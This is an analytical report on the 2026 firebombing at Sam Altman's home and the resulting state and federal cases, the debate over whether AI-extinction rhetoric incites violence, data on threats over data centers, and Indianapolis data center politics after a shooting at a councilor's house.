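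The defendant must have a qualifying diagnosis, and the disorder must have played a significant part in the alleged crime, although judges generally presume that it did unless there is strong evidence against it. The symptoms must be treatable, the defendant must agree to the treatment, and the judge must be satisfied that he would not pose an unreasonable risk of committing a very serious violent crime in the community. The judge can still refuse if all these requirements are met.

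The diversion law excludes murder but not attempted murder. In 2024, a Bay Area judge granted diversion to Dharmesh Patel, a doctor charged with trying to kill his wife and children by driving them off a cliff. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the charges.

Ward did not explain why she was waiting. The most likely obstacle to diversion is public safety, because Wine had found Moreno-Gama dangerous two months earlier. Ward may have wanted to challenge the attempted murder counts first, since a judge would probably find it easier to divert someone accused only of burning a gate. Diversion would not stop the federal case, so Moreno-Gama could complete two years of treatment, have every state charge dismissed and still face at least five years in federal prison.

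### The domestic terrorism question

Craig Missakian, the U.S. attorney, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted "to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials". He did not claim that investigators had found such evidence.

Bloomberg Government left out the condition when it reported the next day that Missakian had said the attack "was being treated as an act of domestic terrorism". Gold, in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*, quoted the condition in full but introduced it by writing that Moreno-Gama could face "charges related to domestic terrorism". That is also misleading, because federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a standalone crime. The mistakes are understandable. The phrase "we will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism" sounds like a decision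 without the first half of the sentence. The agent who swore the affidavit also investigates domestic terrorism, which shows that the FBI was looking into the possibility but not that it had reached a conclusion.

The finding would matter mostly at sentencing. Federal judges start from guidelines that combine the seriousness of the offense, measured in levels, with the defendant's criminal record. If a crime involved or was meant to promote a "federal crime of terrorism", the guidelines raise the offense level by 12, to at least 32, and place even a first offender in the highest criminal history category. The arson offense in this case is on the list of crimes that can qualify, but the weapons offense is not. A judge, not a jury, would make the finding.

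As a rough example, suppose a judge started at level 24, the usual level for trying to burn down a home or for knowingly creating a serious risk of death. A first offender's range would be 51 to 63 months, and the five-year minimum would raise the bottom to 60. With the terrorism increase, the range would be 324 to 405 months, or about 27 to 34 years. The total for the two charges could not exceed 30 years, because the guidelines cannot override the legal maximums.

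The judge would also have to consider whether Moreno-Gama meant to kill. Prosecutors can convict him in federal court without proving that intent, but the dispute over it would probably return at sentencing. If the arson was an attempt at premeditated murder, the starting level under the guidelines becomes 33, which gives a first offender about 11 to 14 years without any finding of terrorism. All of these ranges are advisory, and the judge could go lower because of Moreno-Gama's illness.

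The published evidence for the terrorism sentencing increase is thin. The increase requires a crime calculated to influence the government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. The published lines of Moreno-Gama's document contain no demand of any official. Prosecutors could argue that he hoped a wave of killings would force governments to act, but they would need evidence connecting the attack to that hope, such as a message or an unpublished part of the document.

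The general definition of domestic terrorism is broader because it also covers acts that appear intended to intimidate or coerce "a civilian population". An attack meant to frighten everyone who runs an AI company might fit, although a few dozen executives may not count as a population. Officials could therefore reasonably call the attack terrorism in a speech and still fail to get the longer sentence.

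### What happened after July

The state's preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was first set for 15 May. Moreno-Gama asked for more time, and at the July hearing the judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said the district attorney's "false narrative", as she called it, would come to light there or later.

It is unclear whether the hearing took place that day. Further delays are common when lawyers are waiting for medical reports. If it went ahead, prosecutors needed to show only probable cause, which California courts describe as a strong suspicion that he had committed each offense. The count involving the guard was the most likely to be dismissed, but the judge could still have sent the others to trial.

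The status of the federal case is also unclear. The Constitution requires a grand jury indictment for serious federal crimes unless the defendant waives that right. Prosecutors normally have 30 days from a federal arrest to get one, but both sides can agree to extend the deadline. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July that Moreno-Gama still faced federal charges, so a grand jury had probably indicted him by then or the lawyers had agreed to wait. There is no public confirmation of either, or of any new charge.

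Both cases were probably still open on 5 December 2026, with Moreno-Gama in custody and presumed innocent. A conviction, plea deal or dismissal would very likely have made national news, and none appears to have done so by that date.

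## The argument over rhetoric and the evidence on violence

When Brooke Jenkins announced the charges against Moreno-Gama on 13 April, she asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. She did not say whose rhetoric she meant, but others had already begun to name people.

### Who blamed whom

On 12 April Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks AI may well cause extinction. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes Krishnan calling the firebombing "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas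 "do have consequences".

Altman had first linked the attack to press coverage. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes his blog post from the day of the attack, which mentioned "an incendiary article" about him a few days earlier. He wrote that someone had warned him the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI. He had brushed the warning aside, and now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

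The article was a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow, with a title about whether Altman could be trusted. It drew on interviews with more than 100 people, most of whom described Altman as power-hungry and manipulative, according to Mother Jones (2026). Altman later wrote on X that he had been having a tough day and had chosen the word "incendiary" badly, The Decoder reported. He does not appear to have withdrawn his suggestion that the profile had put him in danger.

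The dates make that suggestion very hard to believe. The profile came out on Monday 6 April, the day Moreno-Gama checked into his San Francisco hotel. Prosecutors say he drove from Texas, which takes more than a day, and wrote the document about killing Altman before he left. The profile could have made him angrier once he was in California, but it almost certainly did not give him the idea. Altman could not have known this when he wrote the post, hours after the attack.

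In the same post, Altman called fear of AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Mother Jones took "tactics" to mean that he considered reporting like the New Yorker's dishonest and a cause of violence. That one word is weak support for such a specific reading, especially since it could also refer to throwing a firebomb.

### The reply from people who warn of extinction

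AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI also argued that without organized, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case is weak evidence for or against it. He had a peaceful movement available and, if the allegations are true, turned to violence anyway, but he had never joined any of its campaigns.

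Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is the longest defense of continuing to warn about extinction. He wants an international treaty that would move the specialized chips used for large AI systems into supervised data centers, and he accepts that states might have to uphold it by force. But he argues that people can predict and avoid force that follows known laws, unlike violence by individuals.

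Yudkowsky also argues that individual violence would not help, even for someone who had given up on morality. Closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, so a climate campaigner who achieves 5 percent of the goal still does some good. If superhuman AI would kill everyone, stopping 5 percent of AI research only delays that outcome slightly. Other researchers would replace the one who was attacked, and other companies would buy the chips. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

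Some critics reply that anyone who sincerely believed Altman might kill everyone would think it right to stop him by force, so people who condemn violence must be either insincere or dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who shares the fear of extinction, collected examples of this argument in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He answered that a person can want to act only in ways that are moral, or only in ways that work, however high the stakes. He is right that the critics' conclusion doesn't follow, since people who feared nuclear war in the 1950s did not usually attack uranium mines.

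The argument that violence is ineffective has a weakness. Moreno-Gama had made much the same argument on the podcast in January, and it apparently did not restrain him for long. A moral rule against killing doesn't depend on a forecast of what will work. Mowshowitz says that campaigners stress ineffectiveness because almost everyone already accepts that violence is wrong. That makes sense in an ordinary debate, but the few people who might be tempted by violence most need to hear the moral reason.

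Mowshowitz also asked people on his own side to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves. He still thought it acceptable to say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, because that is a claim about cause and effect and doesn't condemn a particular person. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the safety community was wrong. But he said people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a reason for extreme action, so preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort".

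### The industry's own predictions

AI executives have made frightening predictions for years. Platformer pointed out that Altman had compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, and that Elon Musk said in 2014 that developers were "summoning the demon". Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found Altman's call for calm unconvincing, particularly because OpenAI had lobbied against bills to regulate companies like itself.

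Jordyn Abrams, an extremism researcher at George Washington University, criticized the executives on different grounds. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), she argued that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and feel freer to break ordinary moral rules. She cited the Islamic State and Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. She wants companies to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism". That advice is easy to follow if the real risk is modest, but it is hard to see how a company that believes its product might kill everyone could be both open and reassuring.

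Wright suspected another cause. He wrote that people who fear AI see wealthy opponents of regulation getting their way and may conclude that they can't influence policy through ordinary politics. His main example was an episode of All In, a podcast popular in Silicon Valley, in which the investor Brad Gerstner argued that AI needed little regulation. Gerstner's firm has stakes worth billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright also mentioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political committee that opposes AI regulation. He held neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky morally responsible for the firebomb.

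### Did the rhetoric contribute?

It is fairly clear that other people's arguments, including those in videos of Yudkowsky, shaped what Moreno-Gama believed. But his essay on extinction also relied on estimates from AI executives and on an Anthropic experiment. If giving him reasons to be afraid counts as helping to incite the attack, as Krishnan suggested, then the AI companies also helped incite it.

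It is harder to establish whether any of this speech made him violent. Good evidence would be a message from someone encouraging him, a text he cited to justify killing, or a sudden change in his behavior after he read something. Nobody has published such evidence. Both campaign groups he had joined online told him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. His most explicit remark about violence before April alluded to the Mangione case, so he may have got the idea of attacking an executive from a killing that had nothing to do with AI. The psychosis his lawyer describes is another possible cause, and it could have acted together with the others.

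A great many people have heard the argument that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anybody, so hearing it is a very poor predictor of violence. The argument could still have a small effect, since one that leads one person in ten million to violence can produce an attack if enough people hear it. Researchers would need many cases to detect an effect that small.

Mowshowitz's view that personal condemnation is the dangerous part has slightly more support. Moreno-Gama's essay described AI executives as "almost nothing like you", and it is probably easier to attack someone after deciding that he is barely human. But the hostility could have come before the description.

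The shooting at Ron Gibson's house can't be used to test any of this, because police have not named a suspect. The note there mentioned only data centers, so it gives no reason to blame people who warn about extinction.

Even proof that a warning contributed to the attack would not settle whether anyone should have kept quiet. Wright separates the question of cause from the question of whether to speak, and thinks the first is worth asking because the answer can help speakers choose better words. Someone who expects a disaster also has to weigh the people who might die if nobody warns them.

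### Counting threats and attacks

Four days after the firebombing, Axios said in *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) that there was "no clear trend" of AI-related violence. Figures published since then only partly change that assessment, and many measure more than violence over AI.

Counts of political violence depend heavily on how it is defined. The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the U.S* (2026) includes threats and intimidation as well as physical attacks. A total based on that definition could include both an angry message to a councilor and the 13 bullets fired at Gibson's home.

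The Bridging Divides Initiative, a nonpartisan research group at Princeton, records threats and harassment against local officials. By April 2026 it had found at least six cases in the previous year that concerned AI policy or data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It recorded 550 events of all kinds in 2025, so AI and data centers accounted for roughly 1 percent of the cases it found, though the two periods don't match exactly.

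The overall number of incidents was high but not clearly rising. Midthun and Spear (2026), in *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials*, report that the Bridging Divides Initiative's count for 2024 was 14 percent above 2023 and 74 percent above 2022. An earlier article by the Princeton team in Just Security (2025) put the total at more than 600, probably for 2024, which would mean slightly fewer incidents in 2025. In the initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026), the count fell from February to March 2026, just before the two April attacks. Counts for recent months are usually too low at first, because the researchers keep finding older cases. The dataset also misses threats that officials never report, and it doesn't cover executives, so the attack on Altman's home would not appear in it.

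National figures rose more sharply. Just Security's *To Counter Rising Political Violence, America Needs to Reinforce Its Early Warning* reports that the Capitol Police opened 58 percent more threat cases concerning members of Congress in 2025 than in 2024. Almost none of this seems to be about data centers. *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* quotes a 2026 note in which the Capitol Police acknowledged that they were not investigating any data center-motivated threats to members of Congress.

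*Public Officials Face Violent Threats Like Never Before* (ASIS International, 2026) reports that the Impact Project, which collects news stories about threats to public servants, found a 2,030 percent increase from 2015 to 2025. This is the most dramatic figure but also one of the least reliable, because reporters became much more interested in such threats over that decade, so some of the increase must reflect the coverage.

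The best source on online threats is The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The center, a security research group, searched mainly X and Reddit for posts about data centers from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds that contained threatening language, a small fraction of the opposition it saw. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and only a small minority named officials or companies. The total number of posts about data centers, threatening or not, jumped in April 2026 and stayed higher, while threats came in short bursts. The researchers judged many of the threats not credible, such as pictures of guillotines posted under a construction announcement.

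Surveys are an even weaker guide. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. The Princeton team writes that most Americans reject violence. Both can be true, because a growing number can still be a minority. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording, because a respondent who approves of "force" may be picturing a shove at a protest. A Gallup survey found that 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt angry about AI, up 9 points in a year, but being angry about AI is very different from approving of violence.

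### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a person associated with Stop AI reportedly threatened employees. The group said it was worried about the person but knew of no specific threat.

On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal described the encounter in July, based on records it had seen, and said it ended without violence or an arrest. The man may have been making a threat, passing on a real warning or suffering from a delusion.

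In May Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, resigned because of death threats over a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a republished Newsweek story, reports that the sender of one message hoped board members would die of Lyme disease, which is cruel but not a threat to act. The township board had voted against rezoning the land, and construction went ahead after a settlement. Officials could therefore face abuse even after siding with a project's opponents.

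In June police arrested five people over an alleged plot to attack a UFC fight at the White House, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors said that an online group one suspect had joined complained about data centers' water use, government corruption and the Jeffrey Epstein files. All five are presumed innocent. Even if the allegations are true, calling this an attack over data centers would overstate their role, since they were one complaint among several and the alleged target was a sports event with the president's guests.

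A month later, Extinction Rebellion activists in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data center, according to The Soufan Center. This was an attack on property over AI infrastructure.

Abrams also includes the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity. They show that people with this fear can become violent, but they are poor evidence of violence against the AI industry, because none of the dead were AI developers. The dead included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent.

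These cases are better evidence of a rise in threats and alarms than of a rise in physical attacks. Some of the apparent increase is probably due to greater attention, since reporters and security staff had a reason after April to record incidents they might previously have ignored. The Miami Herald reported that a "small and growing share" of the opposition has turned to intimidation, but it gave no figures showing that the share had grown.

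### Lawful opposition is a separate count

Peaceful opposition to data centers has grown. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, found that at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion were delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026, roughly matching the scale of opposition in all of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of 2025, Data Center Watch had counted hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 states, according to The Soufan Center (2026). In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data center.

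None of these are acts of violence, and headlines can blur the difference. The Tom's Hardware headline *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* also gives the number of towns that have restricted construction. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings alongside threats to officials. Police can arrest someone at a meeting for refusing to stop talking, so the number of arrests partly depends on how strictly councils enforce their rules.

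The confusion can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The Intercept (2026) obtained reports about opposition to data centers from several fusion centers, the offices where police and federal agencies share intelligence. A Philadelphia police spokesperson, Sgt. Eric Gripp, said that such reports do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. Police have reason to look for threats after someone shot at a councilor's door. But if hundreds of groups are campaigning and researchers can find only a handful of cases a year, police can infer almost nothing about whether a person is dangerous from their opposition to a data center.

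The successes also complicate Wright's suggestion about closed politics. Opponents of data centers were stopping projects at a record rate by ordinary means, so frustration with politics in general does not explain violence on their behalf well. It might still explain a person's anger in a neighborhood that had just lost such a fight, as Martindale-Brightwood had. Wright's suggestion fits violence driven by fear of extinction better, because nobody had come close to getting the treaty that Moreno-Gama wanted.

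### Bodyguards for executives, little for councilors

The Wall Street Journal's July article described executives across the AI industry as fearing for their lives. The Information's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* reported that business was booming for security firms, which have an interest in describing the danger as large.

Spending on executives' safety was already rising before anyone attacked Altman's home. More than a third of S&P 500 companies reported such spending in 2024, up from about a quarter in the preceding four years, according to Moneywise. Meta spent $10.4 million on Mark Zuckerberg's security that year, plus $14 million in additional costs for him and his family. The killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, to which many people date the trend, can explain very little of the 2024 figures because it happened in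 December of that year. OpenAI has not disclosed what it spends on Altman's security.

Local officials have much less protection. Midthun and Spear note that mayors often lack the budget or training to deal with threats. ASIS International reported that candidates for federal office spent five times as much on security in the 2023-24 campaign as in 2015-16. City councilors seldom have that kind of money. Restricting public comment is among the cheapest measures a council can take, but it gives residents less chance to be heard. In a survey by the Princeton team and the research group CivicPulse, 75 percent of local officeholders said that concerns about hostility made them less willing to do things like work on controversial issues or run for higher office.

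Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada told Newsweek that when executives become harder to reach, violence "displaces toward softer, more accessible targets" such as local officials. The April incidents don't show this displacement. Someone shot at Gibson's door four days before the attack on Altman's home, and nothing suggests the shooter had considered an executive first. A person angry about a nearby building would not necessarily see Altman as the better target. Veilleux-Lepage may still be right about future attackers who are angry at AI in general.

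### Machine-breakers and anarchists

Several commentators compared the attacks to the unrest of the Industrial Revolution. The best-known precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. They were mostly skilled workers whose employers were using the machines to cut wages or make inferior goods, at a time when unions were illegal. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" because the workers broke machines to make an employer negotiate.

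Neither April attack looks much like that. Moreno-Gama is accused of acting alone, and his known writings are about extinction rather than his own wages. The note at Gibson's door expressed a local grievance, but the bullets hit a politician's home rather than machinery. The online threats to sabotage data centers are closer, although many were probably never serious. Luddites did sometimes attack people, and in April 1812 a few of them shot and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. The machines stayed in use, and the government, which had already made frame-breaking punishable by death, hanged Horsfall's killers and more than a dozen others the following January.

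Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, quotes Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, who prefers a later comparison, to the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Tomic said that technology changed quickly in that period, institutions lagged behind and some people turned to communism or anarchism. He also said the attacker was most likely "just a disturbed individual". The comparison is loose, and the article overstates the pattern by counting the disputed gunshot of 12 April as a second attack on Altman.

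Still, that period contains a much closer parallel than the Luddites. In July 1892, during a strike at the Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania, a 21-year-old anarchist named Alexander Berkman shot and stabbed the company's manager, Henry Clay Frick, in his office. Berkman was not a steelworker, and the strikers had not asked for his help. He hoped the attack would inspire others to rise up, much as Moreno-Gama's document urged readers to follow his example. Frick survived and was soon back at work. The attack reduced public sympathy for the strikers, and by November the strike had failed.

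## Indianapolis data center politics after the shooting

After the shooting at Ron Gibson's home, opponents of data centers in Indianapolis failed to stop the Metrobloks project in Martindale-Brightwood, which is in Gibson's district. But in August they won a moratorium on new data centers in Marion County that lasts until the end of 2027. Overall, they did better than the Homestead strikers had after the attack on Frick.

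### The Metrobloks project goes ahead

On 4 May, four weeks after the shooting, the City-County Council approved the Metrobloks rezoning. Gibson left it in the batch of Metropolitan Development Commission decisions, as he had promised, so the council held no public hearing on it. Councilor Jesse Brown, who tried and failed to remove it from the batch, told WFYI that no answer would make everyone happy, so the council should at least have held a hearing. The same evening, the council passed Brown's nonbinding resolution urging the commission to pause approvals of "high-impact" data centers. The commission approved another large project in July.

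The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan* reports that five people who live or own homes near the site had already sued on 1 May, together with the Hoosier Environmental Council, a statewide group. They argued that the data center would threaten progress on environmental cleanups, according to WFYI. To win, they have to show that the commission broke the law, skipped a required step or lacked enough evidence, rather than that the data center is a bad idea. The city's own planners recommended approval, which makes this hard to show.

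Gibson called the project a "done deal" in WRTV's *Black Church Coalition demands halt to incentives for data centers*. That was a little too confident while the lawsuit was open, but no court appears to have stopped the project by 5 December. In August Blanchard (2026), a Mirror Indy reporter, wrote that Metrobloks "is building" the data center. Blanchard may have meant only that the company was going ahead with the project, having written the same of a developer that had won approval five weeks earlier. Metrobloks was negotiating with the city over tax breaks, which were still undecided in October.

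### From zoning rules to a moratorium

The city had been approving data centers one at a time, without rules written for them. In April it published a draft ordinance that would create a special zoning district and require a full rezoning and a public hearing for each project, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026). City staff twice postponed the commission's vote, saying they needed time to review comments and refine the wording. In late June they proposed greater distances between data centers and protected areas and lower noise limits, according to Anderson's *Indianapolis tightens proposed data center rules after community feedback* (2026).

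On 1 July the commission voted 5-3 to send the rules to the council. WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026) describes a noise limit of 55 decibels, a little quieter than normal conversation, and a requirement to keep the main building at least 400 feet from the property line. Developers would also have to submit plans for noise, water, electricity and the eventual closure of the site.

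Taken literally, the 400-foot rule would have prevented the Metrobloks project, because a square 14-acre lot is only about 780 feet across and no building on it could be 400 feet from every edge. But the rules would apply only to new projects, so they would not help the people living across the street from this one.

Opponents packed the room on 1 July, and many asked for a moratorium instead. WIBC's headline says the commission rejected a moratorium, while Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026) says it ignored the request. "Ignored" is probably more accurate, because the reported vote was on the zoning rules. Some people shouted expletives at the commissioners as they left.

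Nine days later the council president, Maggie Lewis, announced she would amend the zoning proposal to create a moratorium. She wanted more time to study power use, infrastructure, the environment and the effects on neighborhoods (Cruz, 2026, *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt*). A council committee backed the moratorium 10-3 the following Monday, and the full council passed it 23-1 on 10 August.

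Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican, cast the only vote against the pause, saying the city should set clear standards instead. He also told Blanchard that the pause would end just as new, less experienced councilors took office in 2028, facing developers who had learned a lot in the meantime. The council could avoid much of this problem by finishing the rules before the pause ends. The rules were still under discussion on 5 December, when the city held the first of four open houses about them, according to Focal News' *Indianapolis Opens Data Center Debate to Residents as Moratorium Holds* (2026).

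The council could not put the moratorium into force by itself, because Indiana law requires a council that amends a zoning proposal to send it back to the planning commission. If the commissioners object, the council can still pass it by voting for it again. The commissioners approved the moratorium 6-0 on 19 August, seven weeks after they had passed over the same idea. Mayor Joe Hogsett, who appoints most of the commissioners, had by then said he supported it, which probably helped. The moratorium took effect immediately, Cassel (2026) reported in *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*.

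The ordinance prohibits the "permitting or allowance of new data centers" in the commission's jurisdiction through 31 December 2027, according to Indy Politics. It does not affect three projects that residents had fought and the city had already approved: the Metrobloks data center, a campus that Sabey Data Centers is building in Decatur Township, and one that DC Blox, a developer from Georgia, plans near the Irvington neighborhood.

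### Gibson's position

News reports on the August vote named only Hart, the only councilor who voted no. Of the council's 25 members, 24 voted, so Gibson either voted for the moratorium or was the one member who did not vote.

A yes vote would have been a small shift in Gibson's position on data centers in general, but not a reversal, because the moratorium did not affect the Metrobloks project. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that at a community forum in January, he and other councilors said they did not intend a complete ban. Gibson argued that the city should not treat all data centers the same, because some were bad for the community and others might be a good investment. The moratorium does treat all new data centers the same, but only for 16 months.

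Gibson's support for Metrobloks did not change after the shooting. He defended the project that evening, still supported it in May, and later told WRTV that he was taking part in the negotiations over its tax breaks. He had changed his position most clearly in the autumn of 2025, when he went from requiring community support for the project to defending it without that support.

Gibson's reasons also stayed much the same: the project was small, and the empty lot had done little for the local economy, as Mirror Indy reported. In Indianapolis Monthly's *Getting To The Bottom Of The Data Center Boom*, he acknowledged that speaking in favor was risky when so many people were against it, but said the risk was worth taking to help his community. He probably meant a political risk, since the article was discussing how voters treat data centers as a test for candidates.

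### The campaign against incumbents

In April, organizers of the Black Church Coalition said that councilors who seemed to be defying their constituents over data centers, including Gibson, would face a fight at the next election, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. The coalition later held a press conference to demand that the city give Metrobloks no incentives. About two dozen members attended, and the speakers directed much of their anger at Hogsett, who they said had not agreed to meet despite at least three requests. Pastor Regan Robinson warned that a mayor who denied them access would lose access to their congregations "come campaign season".

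This was a threat to campaign against politicians, which is a legitimate part of elections, unlike shooting at someone's door. The political pressure also began before the shooting. People were already calling for challengers to sitting councilors in January, and clergy were pressing Hogsett about the project in February.

By 4 December, the Indianapolis Business Journal was reporting that data centers had fueled campaigns against incumbent councilors. All council seats are up for election in 2027. In Gibson's district, the most important contest is likely to be the Democratic primary in May. He won the seat in 2023 by beating Danita Hoskin in the primary and then had no Republican opponent, according to the Indianapolis Recorder's *Meet the candidates running for Indianapolis City-County Council District 8*. In early December it was still uncertain who would be on the ballot against him,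 because candidates cannot formally file until January.

Hogsett announced at a church on 22 November that he would not seek a fourth term as mayor, and he did not endorse a successor (Neal-Estes, 2026, *Hogsett won't seek a fourth term as Indianapolis mayor*). After three terms he could have had many reasons to stop, and the coalition's pressure is only a possible one. One of the Democrats hoping to replace him is Vop Osili, a councilor who had declared his candidacy in January. Before the shooting, Osili was among six councilors calling for stronger safeguards on data centers (Rauworth, *City-County Councilors urge stronger guardrails for data center development in Indianapolis*).

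### DC Blox loses its tax breaks

DC Blox wants to build a $2 billion campus on contaminated land where a Ford plant once stood. The commission approved a scaled-back version 6-1 on 15 July while dozens of people protested outside (Anderson, 2026, *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition*). In August, *Eastsiders file judicial review petition for DC Blox data center approval* (Benson, 2026) reported that opponents had asked a court to review the decision.

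DC Blox also sought $113 million in tax breaks for the project, an estimated $92.5 million of which would have gone to future tenants of the buildings. In return, the company would have put about $28.5 million into a community plan. A council committee recommended against the package in November, and on 2 December, five days before the full council was due to vote, the company withdrew its request.

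Hart, who supported the project and whose district includes the site, said he recognized there was "no path forward on votes" (Fenwick, 2026, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks*). DC Blox said it would keep working with the community, but it was unclear whether the company would build without the tax breaks or ask for others.

The withdrawal may be a bad sign for Metrobloks, which needs tax breaks from the same council. Its October offer of $22.5 million for $56 million in tax relief was more generous than DC Blox's, at about 40 cents per dollar of relief compared with 25 cents. But many of the objections in Martindale-Brightwood were not about how much the company would pay.

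### Addresses, security and public comment

The shooting's clearest effect on local policy was a small change to councilors' public ethics disclosure forms. In June, councilors voted to remove their home addresses from the forms, which Axios reported was a response to the attack. The change makes a councilor's house a little harder to find, but it also makes it harder for voters to check that a councilor lives in the district.

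The shooting also led to extra security at council meetings that week, but there is no good evidence that the extra security lasted. A Mirror Indy photograph from 15 July shows protesters going through security at the City-County Building, but such checks are routine at large government buildings and may have had nothing to do with the shooting.

Residents kept coming to meetings after the shooting. They lined up to speak on 1 July, and more than two dozen testified before the council committee on 13 July, according to Mirror Indy. On 10 August the council needed an overflow room. This turnout suggests that fear kept few, if any, opponents of data centers at home, though nobody has published a count from before April for comparison.

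Data center supporters had more reason to be afraid, since whoever shot at Gibson's door had targeted one of them. All but one of the people who testified on 13 July backed a moratorium. Some supporters may have stayed away because of the shooting, but it is at least as likely that few residents ever wanted to testify for a data center. Hart continued to support DC Blox publicly and cast the only vote against the moratorium.

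### Did the shooting lead to the moratorium?

The moratorium came four months after someone left a note reading "No Data Centers", but the council's statements can't establish whether the shooting influenced it. Lewis had called the shooting an attack on democracy, and she later cited utilities, water and planning as reasons for a pause. She would probably have given those reasons even if the shooting had influenced her, since no politician would want to admit to changing a policy because of a gunman.

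The order of the votes is better evidence. If the shooting had frightened officials into opposing data centers, the effect should have been strongest in the first few weeks. Instead, the council approved the project that Gibson had supported. The commission declined to adopt a moratorium in July and approved DC Blox two weeks later. Lewis made her announcement three months after the shooting but nine days after the angry meeting on 1 July.

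Other pressures would have been enough to explain the push for a moratorium. The council had given way to residents before. In 2025, 16 of its members opposed Google's data center in Franklin Township, and Google withdrew, Mirror Indy (2025) reported. Brown said that the council should have passed a moratorium then, but that it was "better late than never", according to Indiana Public Media's *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis* (2026). Councilors also had an election coming. Other parts of the state were pausing data centers too, and the shooting is unlikely to explain all of those pauses. Weddle's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026) reported that a dozen Indiana counties had paused data centers by mid-June and at least 17 by August.

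A filing deadline explains the timing of the lawsuits over the Sabey and Metrobloks projects, which could otherwise be mistaken for a response to the shooting. Indiana gives people 30 days to seek judicial review of a zoning decision. Seven residents of Decatur Township sued over the Sabey project on 17 April, 11 days after the shooting, Mirror Indy reported. That was 30 days after the commission's decision on 18 March. The Metrobloks suit also came on the thirtieth day.

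The shooting could still have had a weaker influence. Some councilors may have been slower to support a pause in the spring because they did not want to seem to reward violence, though none has said so publicly. The shooting may also have convinced some of them that the dispute had become too bitter to continue one project at a time. *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Lewis said the pause would help bring the community together to discuss safeguards. Her remark would fit a council worried about more violence, but it would fit equally well if she was thinking only of the crowd that shouted at the commissioners on 1 July.
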